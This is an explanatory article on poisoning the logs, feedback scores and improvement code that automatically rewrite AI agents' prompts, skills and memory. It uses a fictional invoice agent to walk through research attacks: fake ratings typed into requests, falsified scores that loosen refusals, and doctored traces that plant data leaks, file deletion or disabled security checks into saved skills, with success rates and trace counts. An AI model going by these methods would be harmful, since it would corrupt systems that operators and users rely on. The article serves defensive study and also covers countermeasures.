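# Poisoned conversation logs and tampered improvement code in applications built on external language models

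## How an application learns from its own conversations

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Most companies that build products on one rent access to it from another company that runs it. Their application sends text to the model over the network, through an interface called an API, and receives text back. The company that builds the application (the operator) owns everything around the model, which engineers call the harness: the standing instructions, the saved notes, the tools the model may call, and the code that connects them. When the model works through a task in several steps and uses tools to do so, the whole arrangement is called an agent.

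Many operators now use an agent's past conversations to rewrite parts of its harness. The application records each session, a program reads the records, a language model proposes better instructions, and the agent runs on those instructions from then on. This saves a lot of tedious work, but it also lets anyone who can influence the records, or the program that reads them, influence the agent's later behavior without changing the model.

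### One request

A fictional operator runs an agent that checks invoices for the accounts departments of several client firms. A clerk uploads a supplier's invoice and asks whether it is ready to pay. The application first assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model will see. The prompt contains the system prompt (instructions that open every session), a description of each tool, the clerk's question, and any memory entries (saved notes that the agent retrieves in later sessions) that look relevant. It also contains a catalogue of skills, which are saved instruction files that the agent loads when a task matches them. The invoice agent has one skill, which explains how to check an invoice against a purchase order.

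The application sends the prompt to the model endpoint, meaning a network address and a model name. The model replies with either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as one that looks up the purchase order. If it requests a tool, the application runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the endpoint again, repeating this until the model produces an answer for the clerk.

The application then stores a trace, which contains the request, the steps, the tool results, the answer and any rating. All these traces together form the conversation log. Keeping only questions and answers would take less space, but it would lose most of what an improvement program needs. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Alibaba that rewrites skills from many users' sessions. It records every intermediate step because most failures of a skill are procedural. A badly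 formatted argument or a tool call in the wrong order can make a task fail without leaving any sign in the final response.

Because the application records everything the invoice agent reads, the agent's trace contains the supplier's invoice. The log therefore includes text written by people who have no account with the operator and may never have heard of it.

The rating can come from users or be generated automatically. *Self-Evolving Agents*, a developer guide from OpenAI, describes using thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons with room for a written comment, or having a second language model score each answer against set criteria. *Introducing Langsmith Engine*, a product announcement from LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, lists negative user feedback, tool errors, timeouts and failed automatic evaluations among the signals the product looks for.

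None of this changes the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. Unless the provider changes the model, any lasting change in the agent's behaviour has to come from the harness or from the data and tools the agent uses.

### One night's rewriting

Each night the invoice operator's improvement code, the program that reads the log and writes the revision, picks 30 of the day's sessions. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on this kind of system, used the same number, so it is realistic. The code can select sessions by date range or by a more sophisticated rule. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, sells a service that generates new system prompts and tool descriptions from an agent's traces. According to AWS's *AgentCore optimization*, the customer specifies a set of logs and a time window, and can choose to keep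 only the sessions whose success score falls below a threshold.

The improvement code puts the 30 traces and the current skill into a prompt and sends it to the language model that writes the revision, called the optimizer model. This may well be the same model that runs the agent. In the SkillClaw experiments, one model, Qwen3-Max, did the users' tasks, wrote the revisions and judged them. SkillClaw's optimizer can refine a skill, create a new one or make no change. It reads successful and failed sessions together to see which parts of a skill to leave alone and which to fix.

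Suppose that in four of the 30 sessions the invoice agent compared a total in euros with a purchase order in dollars and reported a false mismatch. The optimizer model adds a line to the skill telling the agent to convert currencies before comparing amounts. The improvement code saves the file, and in the morning every client's agent loads it, including those at firms that never had the problem.

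A careful operator tests the new text before saving it. SkillClaw picks relevant tasks from the day's sessions, runs them with the old skill and the new one, and has the model compare the outcomes. The new skill goes out to users the next day only if it does better. The loop in OpenAI's guide runs until the score passes a target, 0.8 in its example, or until ten attempts have failed, at which point engineers get an alert. Ma and colleagues conclude from their test that the deployed skills do not get worse over time. This holds for what the comparison measures, task success and stable execution, but a new line that does harm without affecting either could pass. The test tasks also come from the same day's log as the revision, so a person who contributes sessions may influence both the revision and the tasks used to test it. As Chen and colleagues note, SkillClaw's quality checks are optional,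 and none of them evaluates whether the source of a session is trustworthy.

Chen and colleagues give the cycle a compact form:

S(t+1) = S(t) ⊕ E(F(T(t)), S(t))

Here t counts the cycles, T(t) is the pool of traces available in cycle t, and F is the filter that selects traces from it. The optimizer, E, takes the selected traces and the current saved instructions, S(t), and produces a change. The symbol ⊕ means merging that change into S(t), which gives S(t+1), the instructions the agent will load next. For the invoice agent, T is the day's sessions, F picks the 30, E writes the line about currencies, and S is the skill file. Chen and colleagues wrote the rule for skills, but it fits a system prompt or a set of memory entries just as well.

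S appears on both sides of the equation, so anything added to the skill one night stays there unless a later cycle removes it. It may also become harder to remove, because SkillClaw's optimizer treats the current skill as the source of truth and preserves guidance that successful sessions support. If a bad line causes no visible problems during a day of successful sessions, it would look like guidance worth keeping.

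The hosted model affects the rule's result in two ways, although the rule has no symbol for it. It wrote the agent's part of every trace in T, and E uses a language model, often the same one, to do its work. An operator who sees a strange new line in S therefore has at least three places to look (the log, the code and the model), but cannot inspect the model.

### What a cycle can write

A cycle can produce a new prompt, a skill, memory entries or a training set. A new prompt, like the one the AWS service produces, opens every later session, while a skill applies only when a task matches it. For memory entries, Anthropic's *Dreams* documents a process in which a model reads between 1 and 100 past sessions along with an existing memory store and produces a new, reorganized store. A training set is a collection of examples that someone then uses to fine-tune a model (train it a little further).

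The training set differs from the other three because fine-tuning on it changes the model's weights, while the others change only text that a person can read. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) makes the same distinction, dividing self-improving agents into those that update the model's parameters and those that update the harness. Both kinds use the same raw material. Trivedy (2026), in *Improving Agents is a Data Mining Problem*, treats harness engineering and further training as a single task of curating data at scale.

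### Who does this already

Developers still make many improvements by hand. A developer reads a trace, notices that the agent called the wrong tool, and edits the prompt. LangChain counts this as learning too, with a human in the loop. During 2026, the large vendors began selling automated versions of this process.

In May 2026, LangChain released its Engine in public beta. It monitors production traces, groups failures into named issues and drafts a change to the prompt or the code, which a developer reviews and merges. Anthropic announced its own process as a research preview the same month, in *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), and named the legal-software company Harvey as a user. AWS's trace-based recommendations were generally available in 14 regions by June, according to its *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore introduces new optimization capabilities to continuously improve agents* (2026).

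Vendors differ on how much a person must review. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore launches capabilities for optimizing agent performance in preview* (2026), which AWS published when the preview opened in May, promised that every recommendation would need the customer's approval before it shipped. Anthropic lets the customer choose whether to review changes to memory or have them applied automatically. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* also leaves the choice to the developer. A common starting point is for a person to approve each change, but the same loop can open, merge and deploy changes by itself, and OpenAI expects more automation as the operator comes to trust the tests. LangChain hopes that well-understood problems will eventually be fixed without human review. Verheyden (2026), writing for Langfuse, which makes a competing tracing tool, agrees that agents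 can already run almost every step of the loop but calls handing over the whole loop a mistake.

These sources are vendors describing their own products. They are good evidence that tools for improving an application from its production traces are commonly sold, but they don't reliably show how many customers have switched the review off.

### Poisoning, backdoors and integrity

Poisoning means placing or altering data so that a system that learns from it changes in the way the attacker wants. A backdoor is unwanted behaviour that appears only when a chosen condition, the trigger, is present. Poisoning is a method and a backdoor is a result, and either can occur without the other. If doctored sessions lead the optimizer to drop the purchase-order check from the invoice skill altogether, the skill has been poisoned but has no backdoor, and somebody will probably notice within days. If the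 sessions lead it to drop the check only for one supplier's invoices, the skill has a backdoor that ordinary testing could miss for a long time. An intruder who typed the same exception straight into the skill file would create a backdoor without poisoning. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* studies backdoors created through poisoning by an attacker who can only submit tasks.

Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of test requests on which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs, but their definitions vary. Chen and colleagues count a success when the rewritten skill newly contains the target behaviour, without executing the skill. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, count harmful answers from the model and report the largest rise at any step of the optimization. The percentages from these two studies are therefore not directly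 comparable.

NIST's *data integrity* (NIST is the American standards institute) defines integrity as the property that nobody has altered data in an unauthorized manner since it was created, transmitted or stored. An integrity check tests for this by comparing something with a known, approved version. It doesn't test whether the data was true to begin with. If a clerk lies to the invoice agent and the application records the lie accurately, the trace still has integrity. IADC's *Data Integrity*, a drilling-industry glossary, reproduces a note from an industrial security standard that limits the term to the constancy of data values and excludes the trustworthiness of their source.

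Provenance is the record of where a piece of data or text came from and what was done to it. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a memory product that keeps such a record. Its audit log links each memory to the agent and session that produced it, and the operator can roll back to an earlier version. The log would lead an investigator to the right session, but the investigator would still have to find out whether material in that session, such as an invoice, was genuine.

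### Five positions from which to interfere

What an attacker can do depends mostly on where the attacker stands. The table uses the letters of the update rule.

| Position | In the invoice example | What it can alter | What it cannot reach directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | A clerk at a client firm | Their own requests, replies and ratings, and so a share of T | Other users' traces, F, E and S |
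| Author of content the agent reads | A supplier who writes an invoice | Tool results inside other people's traces, and possibly what the agent does or saves to memory in those sessions | F, E and the rest of the log |
| Someone who can write to the log store | An employee or intruder with database access | Any trace, including its ratings; can add or delete whole sessions, and so controls T | F, E and S |
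| Someone who can change the improvement code or a library it uses | A maintainer of a software package that the code imports | F, the instructions that go to the optimizer model, and the step that saves the result, and so S whatever the log contains | The model itself |
| Model provider or intermediary | The company behind the API, or a service that relays calls to it | The agent's replies, and so T; the optimizer model's output, and so the result of E | The operator's stored files and code |

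Users and content authors can attack the application without breaking into it. Chen and colleagues model their attacker as a legitimate but untrusted contributor of sessions, who can read the public skill but cannot see the other traces, change the filter or edit any skill. That access was enough for the attack to succeed in most of their trials. One person can also open several accounts and appear to be several users who agree independently. The operator also cannot count on anyone reading the sessions. Zhao and colleagues point out that a vendor may see only the overall results of an optimization run and never the individual customer requests, because those requests are private.

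*Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, from the software-security foundation OWASP, documents a case outside invoicing in which the author of content could exploit a flaw, named MemoryTrap by its finders. A developer copied a code repository, let a coding agent help with it and approved the installation of a dependency. Malicious text from the project then reached the agent's persistent memory and, through the system prompt, affected later sessions in unrelated projects. The attack needed the developer's approval, but developers routinely approve such installations.

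Real attackers will not always fit one row of the table. Zhao and colleagues separate the queries that go into an optimizer from the feedback that scores them, and consider an attacker who has taken over an outside scoring service. This attacker can write only to one field in each trace, which is a narrow form of access to the log store. In their experiments, tampering with that field did more damage than sending harmful queries. An attacker could also gain access by compromising telemetry, the software that collects traces and sends them to the log. Chen and colleagues list compromised telemetry among the plausible sources of poisoned records.

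They exclude a compromised model from their study, which is a reasonable way to keep an experiment clean, but an operator can't rule one out. The provider, or a reseller or gateway that relays the calls, can serve a different or altered model under the name the customer asked for, which is known as model substitution. Each of them routinely handles both the agent's conversations and the optimizer's revisions.

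## False feedback in automatic prompt rewriting

The system prompt is the simplest part of an agent for improvement code to rewrite, because there is only one and every session starts with it. Programs that rewrite prompts, called prompt optimizers, usually use a score to tell good answers from bad ones. Tampering with that score does more damage than sending harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues found that typing text that resembles a score into a request also makes the resulting prompt less restrictive.

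### How an optimizer rewrites a prompt

Most of the experiments below use TextGrad, an optimizer that its developers published in *Nature* in 2025. A gradient is the set of numbers that a training program uses to adjust a model's weights in the right direction. TextGrad imitates that procedure, using written criticism instead of numbers.

Suppose the invoice operator runs TextGrad on ten of the day's questions. The model answers each question using the current system prompt. An evaluator, which can be a language model or a separate program that outputs a number, judges each answer. The optimizer model receives the answer and its evaluation and writes a criticism, perhaps that the answer reported a mismatch without naming the invoice line. Another call turns that criticism into advice about the prompt, and a final call rewrites the prompt to follow the advice. TextGrad then repeats the process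 with the new prompt and ten more questions.

Liao, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2026), in *CPInj*, a study of attacks on shared prompts, write the middle of this procedure in the notation of calculus:

∂E/∂p = ∂E/∂r · ∂r/∂p

Here p is the prompt, r is the response and E is the evaluation. Each fraction stands for a piece of text. ∂E/∂r is the criticism of the response, and ∂r/∂p is the advice about the prompt that the model derives from that criticism. TextGrad doesn't multiply anything, so the formula is only an analogy, but it shows that the procedure is vulnerable at E. If E is false, the criticism and the advice both address the wrong fault.

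Other optimizers give the optimizer model different evidence. OPRO shows it earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better one. DSPy treats an application as a program made of several model calls, and searches for the prompts and worked examples that score best on a metric the developer supplies. GEPA gives the optimizer model whole traces. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), which used GEPA to write a defensive instruction, describes a model reading the traces, diagnosing why a candidate prompt failed and proposing a targeted revision. GEPA also runs an evolutionary search, which keeps several candidates as long as no other candidate beats them on every measure. An attacker would presumably target the scores in OPRO, whereas GEPA shows the optimizer model far more of the log, including text written by strangers.

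### The experiment

Zhao and colleagues published the final version of their study in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. They ran TextGrad with GPT-4.1 as both the answering model and the optimizer. The starting prompt was one sentence that described the model as a helpful assistant. The requests came from HarmBench, a public collection of requests that a safe model should refuse. The team used 100 for training and another 300 for testing. Each run had 50 steps of 10 requests, or five passes through the training set.

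A separate scoring model rated each answer for helpfulness, and the optimizer's instructions were to raise that rating. To see what the rewriting had done, the team put the test requests to the model under the rewritten prompts and had a classifier, helped by some fixed rules, decide which answers were harmful. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share that were. The headline measure compares the worst step with the start:

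ΔASR = max(ASR₁, …, ASR₅₀) − ASR₀

Zhao and colleagues chose the maximum because there is no agreed number of steps, so an operator might stop at any step and deploy the resulting prompt. With 300 test requests, a change of 0.01 is three requests.

| What the attacker contributed | What the real score measured | Starting rate | Highest rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
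| Harmful requests | Helpfulness, from a scoring model that separates it more strictly from safety | 0.08 | 0.24 | +0.16 |
| Harmful requests | Correctness | 0.08 | 0.27 | +0.18 |
| Harmful requests and control of the score | Harmfulness, presented as helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.54 | +0.48 |
| Harmful requests with fake ratings | Helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.30 | +0.23 |
| Harmful requests with fake ratings | Correctness | 0.08 | 0.56 | +0.48 |
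| Fake ratings, 10% of the data poisoned | Helpfulness | 0.08 | 0.18 | +0.10 |
| Fake ratings, with request boundaries marked | Helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.15 | +0.07 |

Some of the changes differ by 0.01 from the gap between the two rates, presumably because of rounding.

### Why the score outweighs the requests

Harmful requests on their own made the prompt slightly safer. After the first batch, the optimizer model rewrote the prompt to put safety first and refuse such requests, although its instructions mentioned only helpfulness. The measure takes the worst of 50 steps, so a change of −0.02 means every rewritten prompt in that run did better than the one-sentence original.

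Zhao and colleagues suspected that the helpfulness rating partly explained this result, because a scoring model trained on human preferences may give low marks to harmful answers even when its score is labeled "helpfulness". They therefore tried two other honest metrics with the same requests. The success rate rose by 0.16 or 0.18, although the only change was the operator's choice of a metric that gave the model less credit for refusing. The finding that harmful requests achieve nothing therefore holds for only one of the three metrics they tried.

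Requests show the optimizer model what people ask for, but scores determine which answers count as successes, and the optimizer rewrites the prompt to get more of them. If complying with a dangerous request scores higher than refusing it, the optimizer is likely to treat the refusal as a fault in the prompt and add an instruction to refuse less.

In the run with the falsified score, the optimizer model still had instructions to improve helpfulness, but more harmful answers received higher scores. By the end of the first pass through the data, it had written a prompt that told the model to refuse only where the evaluation metric penalized an answer, so refusals depended on the falsified score.

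A falsified score can be harder for a reviewer to spot than a malicious request in a log, because a false 0.9 looks the same as a real one. An attacker could falsify scores by taking over an outside scoring service, corrupting the people who label answers, or changing the scoring function in the operator's own code.

Requests written to steer an optimizer may achieve more than HarmBench requests, which are blunt and were not designed for that purpose. In *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, the attacker tunes tasks in advance on a copy of the learning system and supplies each task's reference answer. If the system grades the agent's work against that answer, the attacker also influences the feedback.

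### Ratings typed into a request

An ordinary user can't edit the operator's score column but can write anything in a request. Zhao and colleagues appended a short string, formatted like a feedback field, to the training requests. The string contained a 10 for requests likely to draw a harmful answer and a 0 for low-risk requests. They left the genuine helpfulness scores in place. The highest success rate in this run was 0.30, or about 90 of the 300 test requests, compared with about 21 at the start.

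The attacker needs to know which requests the model tends to answer harmfully. Because a customer-facing product answers anyone, the attacker can keep submitting requests until they find a modest set that reliably produces harmful answers. The attack requires no access to the scoring model.

The attack works because the optimizer model receives the whole batch as one stretch of text. The improvement code has a record of which text came from the scorer and which from a user, but loses the distinction when it pastes them together. A user's line that looks like a rating can then pass for one. Zhao and colleagues took the idea from prompt injection, an attack in which text hidden in a document or message gets a model to follow it as an instruction. The fake rating supplies false evidence instead of an instruction, and the optimizer model draws the wrong conclusion from it while working as intended.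 The fake ratings also agree with one another across a batch, which probably helps. It doesn't seem to matter that a rating of 10 was far out of range, given that the genuine helpfulness scores averaged about 0.6.

Fake ratings did the most damage when the genuine score measured correctness. The success rate then peaked at 0.56, slightly above the 0.54 in the run where the attacker fully controlled the score. This is probably the study's most worrying result for operators, because when the metric did not measure safety, a user who could only type did as much harm as an attacker who controlled the scoring service.

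These experiments used plain requests and answers, with no tools. In the invoice application, a supplier could put a fake rating in an invoice, and the rating would reach the optimizer model if the improvement code passed on tool results. This attack seems likely to work for the same reason, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test it. They also didn't test systems that use ratings to train a model's weights, where false ratings would do a different kind of damage.

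### Marking where a request ends

If the problem comes from pasting requests and scores together, marking where each request begins and ends should help. Zhao and colleagues had the improvement code put an opening and a closing marker around every request before passing the batch to the optimizer model. The fake ratings were still there, but now visibly inside the user's text. The change in success rate fell from +0.23 to +0.07, and the average helpfulness score returned to 0.61, the same as in the run without fake ratings. This is good evidence that the defence works and that pasting requests and scores together caused the problem. The defence adds little more than a few characters to each request.

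With the defence in place, the worst prompt still let through 15% of the test requests, compared with 5% when the attacker sent no fake ratings. The defence also assumes that the attacker cannot interfere with the markers, but a real attacker might learn what they look like and type a closing marker into the request. An operator can guard against that by changing the markers on every run or by stripping anything similar from users' text, but the study didn't test this attack or either precaution.

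Markers also don't protect the genuine score. An attacker who has taken over the scoring service can send a false score in the proper field with the proper formatting. A user may also be able to manipulate an uncompromised scorer through the answer it is grading. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on models that grade other models, describes superficial strings that consistently receive high scores without any real reasoning. It also covers an attack called JudgeDeceiver, for which three detection methods missed between 40% and 100% of the manipulated inputs.

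Zhao and colleagues suggest running several independent metrics and raising an alarm when they diverge, but leave this for future work. They also noticed that the average helpfulness score fell by 0.04, to 0.57, under the fake-rating attack, and propose using such a drop as a warning sign. A drop that small would be easy to miss in a single run, and the correctness metric fell by only 0.01.

A more direct precaution is to test each new prompt for safety, using a measure that never passes through the feedback channel. *SAPO* (Boateng, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) builds such a check into the optimizer. One agent proposes prompts, another attacks them, a third measures accuracy, and the selection favours candidates above a minimum security score. The resulting prompts got perfect security scores against HarmBench, and their aggregated task accuracy was at least 2.6% higher than with methods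 that optimized for a single objective. The experiments didn't include poisoned feedback. Such a test should still detect a general loosening of safety like the one Zhao and colleagues produced, because they detected it with HarmBench themselves, but it would probably miss a backdoor.

### How far to trust the numbers

Most of the runs trained only on harmful requests, whereas a real conversation log would also contain harmless ones. The run with 10% poisoned data is more realistic. Zhao and colleagues drew 90% of its requests from a mostly harmless collection and the rest from HarmBench, and the success rate rose by 0.10. They compare this with the change of −0.02 in the run without fake ratings, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because in that run the optimizer model made the prompt safer in response to a batch of only harmful requests. One harmful request in ten might not provoke the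 same response, so the success rate could have risen even without the fake ratings. The study has no run with the same mixture and no attack, so we can't tell how much of the 0.10 increase the attack caused.

If the improvement code picks 30 sessions a night, as the invoice operator's does, one attacker would need to supply only three of them to poison ten percent of the data.

The maximum over 50 steps also needs careful interpretation, because it will overstate the usual level of a quantity that fluctuates. Davari, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation*, find that optimizers of this type are unstable and drift in meaning even without an attacker. They attribute this to learning mainly from failures and making little use of correct answers.

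Some of the study's other figures suggest that this happened. Zhao and colleagues also counted how often the success rate rose from one step to the next, which would be about half the time if it varied at random. It rose in 49% of steps without fake ratings and in 44% with them, so it doesn't seem to have climbed steadily. In the run with the falsified score it rose in 59% of steps, which is more of a trend, but the average harm score over that run was 0.18, while the success rate peaked at 0.54. The paper doesn't define the average precisely, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable, but the worst prompts probably didn't last long. The published snapshots from that run also suggest this, since the prompt at the end of the second pass again contained rules about when and how to refuse.

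An operator who stopped at an arbitrary step would therefore usually do better than the table implies. But one who kept the best-scoring prompt might not, because when the score secretly rewards harm, that prompt is likely to be one of the most harmful.

Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment once and give no estimate of how much the results would vary between runs. The difference between −0.02 and +0.48 is probably too large to be due to chance, but the one between +0.07 and +0.10 could easily vanish or reverse in a second run. The results support the broad ordering (honest safety-minded score, then fake ratings, then a falsified score) more strongly than any particular figure.

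### Newer models and other optimizers

Two checks in the study tested whether the problem is specific to GPT-4.1 or TextGrad. With Trace, a quite different optimizer, the falsified score raised the success rate by 0.45. With GPT-5.1 in both roles, the rate rose from about 0.01 to 0.24. The newer model started out much safer and was less harmful at its worst, but the false feedback still made it much more harmful. Both checks assume that the attacker controls the score. The evidence on fake ratings, and on the markers that reduce their effect, comes only from GPT-4.1 with TextGrad.

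*When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (2026) deliberately uses more recent optimizers to get past models' safeguards. SIMBA, GEPA and MIPROv2 all raised the average danger rating of the answers on every model in the study, with SIMBA raising it most. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rating began at 0.046 and rose sevenfold. This agrees with the falsified-score result that an optimizer set to seek harmful answers can find them, even on a model with strong safeguards. The study doesn't show that an outsider could redirect someone else's optimizer through chat messages. No one seems to have published a direct repeat of the fake-rating attack on newer models.

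### Prompts merged from several clients

When an operator's customers won't let their conversations leave their own systems, each customer can run the optimizer on its own data and send only the improved prompt to a central server. The server joins the prompts end to end or has a model summarize them, then sends the result back to every customer for another round. Customers don't see each other's data, but each contributes text to a prompt that all of them use.

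*CPInj*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, studies an attack by one malicious client. This client has more power than a user whose requests end up in a log, because it sends the server a finished prompt, but its text has to survive the merging and the other clients' later attempts to improve the result. The malicious client runs TextGrad with a critic that marks accurate answers as failures and steers the prompt toward producing one subtle, plausible mistake. Other critics in the loop steer it toward wording that keeps its priority when summarized, matches the style of the shared prompt and doesn't look suspicious to a detector.

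Liao and colleagues tested this with three clients, one of them malicious, over three rounds of merging. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on five sets of questions in mathematics, logic and medicine. Accuracy fell by 3 to 63 points across all 15 combinations of model and question set. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 72% to 17% and GPT-4o from 71% to 51%. With one malicious client among 15, the attack on GPT-4o-mini was weaker but still lowered accuracy.

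The accuracy figures are a better guide here than the attack success rates. Liao and colleagues count a success whenever the model answers a question correctly under the original prompt and wrongly under the final one, but almost any change of prompt will flip some answers in each direction. In one mathematics test, a simpler attack lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only one point and still had a success rate of 30%. The results also depend heavily on the number of rounds. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on PubMedQA was 59% after three rounds under attack, 21% after five and 60% after ten, compared with 75% to 77% without an attack.

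Liao and colleagues also tried a narrower attack, closer to what someone defrauding the invoice operator would want. They tried to make the model answer "unknown" to questions about a chosen group of people while behaving normally otherwise. This was evidently harder than damaging the shared prompt in general. The attack worked on 26% of the targeted questions, but the model also began declining to answer roughly 32% of the others, having declined none before.

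Four existing detectors, which inspect each client's prompt separately, protected inconsistently. On one set of mathematics problems, adding a detector lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy under attack from 44% to 27%. Liao and colleagues propose a different defence, in which the server has a model compare the merged prompt with the original task description and remove whatever doesn't serve the task. This brought GPT-4o's accuracy on PubMedQA back to 72%, but made Qwen3-32B worse on the logic questions. When they let the attacker also optimize against the new defence, GPT-4o's accuracy on PubMedQA dropped to 49%, slightly below its level with no defence. On the other four sets of questions, the adapted attack lowered accuracy by one to six points.

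## Poisoned traces that turn into saved skills

Improvement code that writes skills searches each session for steps worth repeating. An attacker can exploit this by supplying sessions in which a harmful step appears to be the reason a task succeeded, and doesn't need to falsify a score to do so. In the main experiment on this attack, three such sessions in a batch of 30 were usually enough to get the step written into the skill.

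### How traces become a skill

Most of the experiments use SkillClaw, Trace2Skill or SkillOpt. SkillClaw works much like the invoice operator's nightly cycle. Ma and colleagues let the optimizer model choose changes through open-ended reasoning, so no fixed rule sets how many sessions must support a new line, but the model's instructions favour leaving the skill alone when the evidence is weak or ambiguous.

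Trace2Skill divides the work into stages. As *Trace2Skill* (2026) explains, an agent first works through a set of tasks while the program collects the traces. Separate model calls then study the traces in parallel, and each proposes a patch. Some calls search successful traces for reusable solutions, while others search failed ones for missing guidance. The program then merges the patches into one skill, which is a folder containing a main instruction file and any scripts or reference documents that go with it. The aim is

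P(S*) > P(S₀)

where S₀ is the old skill, S* is the new one, and P is the share of unseen test tasks that the agent passes.

SkillOpt keeps the skill in a single document and makes small edits to it. According to *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), a comparison of methods for improving skills, SkillOpt runs the old and new versions on the same validation cases and saves the new one only if its average score is strictly higher. Operators have reason to want such a program. *SkillOpt* (2026) reports that, on five benchmarks with GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, its skills scored 5 to 57.5 points higher than using no skill, and beat a human-written skill on all five.

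Programs of this kind generally look for recurring patterns. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026), a survey, explains that raw traces mix successful steps with irrelevant and failed ones, so a reliable method has to find what several traces have in common. This is sensible engineering, but an attacker who knows about it can supply several traces that share a malicious pattern.

Chen and colleagues express the attacker's task as three conditions that must all hold:

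Success = Inclusion ∧ Attribution ∧ Realization

Inclusion means the poisoned traces get past the filter and reach the optimizer model. Attribution means the model credits the harmful step with the outcome, instead of treating it as noise or as one user's habit. Realization means the step survives summarizing and merging and ends up in the final text. Attribution sets skills apart from a store of old records. A poisoned record in such a store can do harm as soon as the agent retrieves it, whereas a poisoned trace can do harm only if the optimizer model draws a general lesson from it.

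### Three poisoned traces in thirty

Chen and colleagues published their attack, PoisonedEvolution, in August 2026. They tested it mainly on SkillClaw, with a spreadsheet skill, using 300 traces of an agent doing spreadsheet tasks. Each trial used a batch of 30 traces, three of which the team had rewritten so that a chosen behaviour seemed to help complete the task. The team left the tasks and their outcomes unchanged. They then ran one improvement cycle and used rules fixed in advance to check whether the behaviour had newly appeared in the skill.

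The four target behaviours represented leaking data, deleting source files, installing software from an attacker's server and switching off security checks. Across six optimizer models, the target behaviour entered the skill in 546 of 600 trials, or 91%. GPT-5.4 wrote it in 70 of 100 trials, MiniMax-M2.5 in 87, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 94 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in 95. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B wrote it every time. Most of GPT-5.4's failures involved the attacker's server, which it added in only 7 of 25 trials, whereas it switched off checks in 24 of 25. Changing the optimizer model therefore helps against some attacks but hardly at all against others.

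The attack succeeded less often on Trace2Skill, in 369 of 600 trials (61.5%). The team mixed three doctored failures with 27 genuine ones and made it look as if the doctored ones had failed because the agent left out the target behaviour, so that the optimizer would add that behaviour as a repair. This worked in 124 of 150 trials for deleting files but in only 28 of 150 for switching off security checks, which had been the easiest behaviour to plant through SkillClaw (146 of 150). Chen and colleagues think that disabling a check doesn't look like a plausible fix for a failed spreadsheet task, although it can pass as ordinary workflow advice in a session that went well.

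These rates are probably higher than an operator with every protection enabled would see, because the team switched off SkillClaw's optional quality checks. The team also used harmless stand-ins for the four behaviours. For the data leak, the spreadsheet skill gained a formula that referred to a dummy web address. For the deletion, it gained a cleanup step confined to a temporary folder. An optimizer model might well accept such a step more readily than an instruction to destroy a client's files.

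The team also measured only the skill's text, not whether an agent would act on it. They tested whether one poisoned skill was still useful, and an agent with that skill solved 20 of 100 ordinary tasks, two more than an agent with no skill. They did not compare it with a skill learned from clean traces.

### Repetition and credit

For one optimizer model, Chen and colleagues varied the number of poisoned traces and the size of the batch.

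| Poisoned traces | Traces in the batch | Poisoned share | Trials in which the behaviour entered the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3.3% | 5 of 25 |
| 2 | 30 | 6.7% | 21 of 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 10% | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 10 | 30% | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 100 | 3% | 22 of 25 |
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 0 of 5 |

The number of poisoned traces seems to matter much more than their share of the batch. One poisoned trace in 30 succeeded in 20% of trials, while three in 100, almost the same share, succeeded in 88%. An operator would therefore gain little from diluting the poisoned traces by reading more sessions each night, at least up to 100 sessions. The jump in success from one trace to two fits the purpose of these programs, which is to ignore accidents and keep what recurs.

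The way a trace presents the behaviour also matters. When the poisoned traces tied the behaviour to the outcome of the task, it entered the skill in all 25 trials. It entered in 8 of 25 when it appeared at one point in otherwise normal traces, and in 11 of 25 when the team scattered it in fragments across traces. Even these lower rates are a concern, because an attacker who fails can try again the next night.

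Another test varied how closely the behaviour fitted the work. A version built into the spreadsheet steps succeeded in 25 of 25 trials, a generic reporting instruction in 18, and a version placed in a side message in none. Chen and colleagues changed both the wording and the position, so the test doesn't show which mattered.

### The numbers applied to the invoice agent

The obvious way to defraud the invoice operator is to make the skill drop the purchase-order check for one supplier, which Chen and colleagues would call weakening a safety check. If the operator's program learns from successful sessions, as SkillClaw does, this is the kind of change it accepts most easily. A program that analyzes failures, as Trace2Skill does, would be harder to attack this way.

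The attacker also needs the poisoned sessions to be among the 30 that the improvement code selects. Suppose one client firm runs the agent on its own servers and uploads the traces, and a dishonest employee there can edit 15 of the 600 sessions that reach the operator each day. If the code picks at random, the batch will contain none of the 15 on about 46% of nights, one on 37%, two on 14%, and three or more on 3%. Applying the measured success rates of 20% for one poisoned session, 84% for two and 100% for three or more gives the attacker about a 22% chance each night, and about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in ten nights. These figures are only a rough guide, because they assume that the rates for spreadsheets carry over to invoices and that the nights are independent. Still, they show that a patient attacker could succeed by editing a modest share of the log, because poisoned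 content stays in the skill once it gets in.

Picking only badly rated sessions could make things worse. If 60 of the day's sessions fall below the threshold, including all 15 doctored ones because the employee gave them a thumbs-down, the batch of 30 will contain seven or eight doctored sessions on average.

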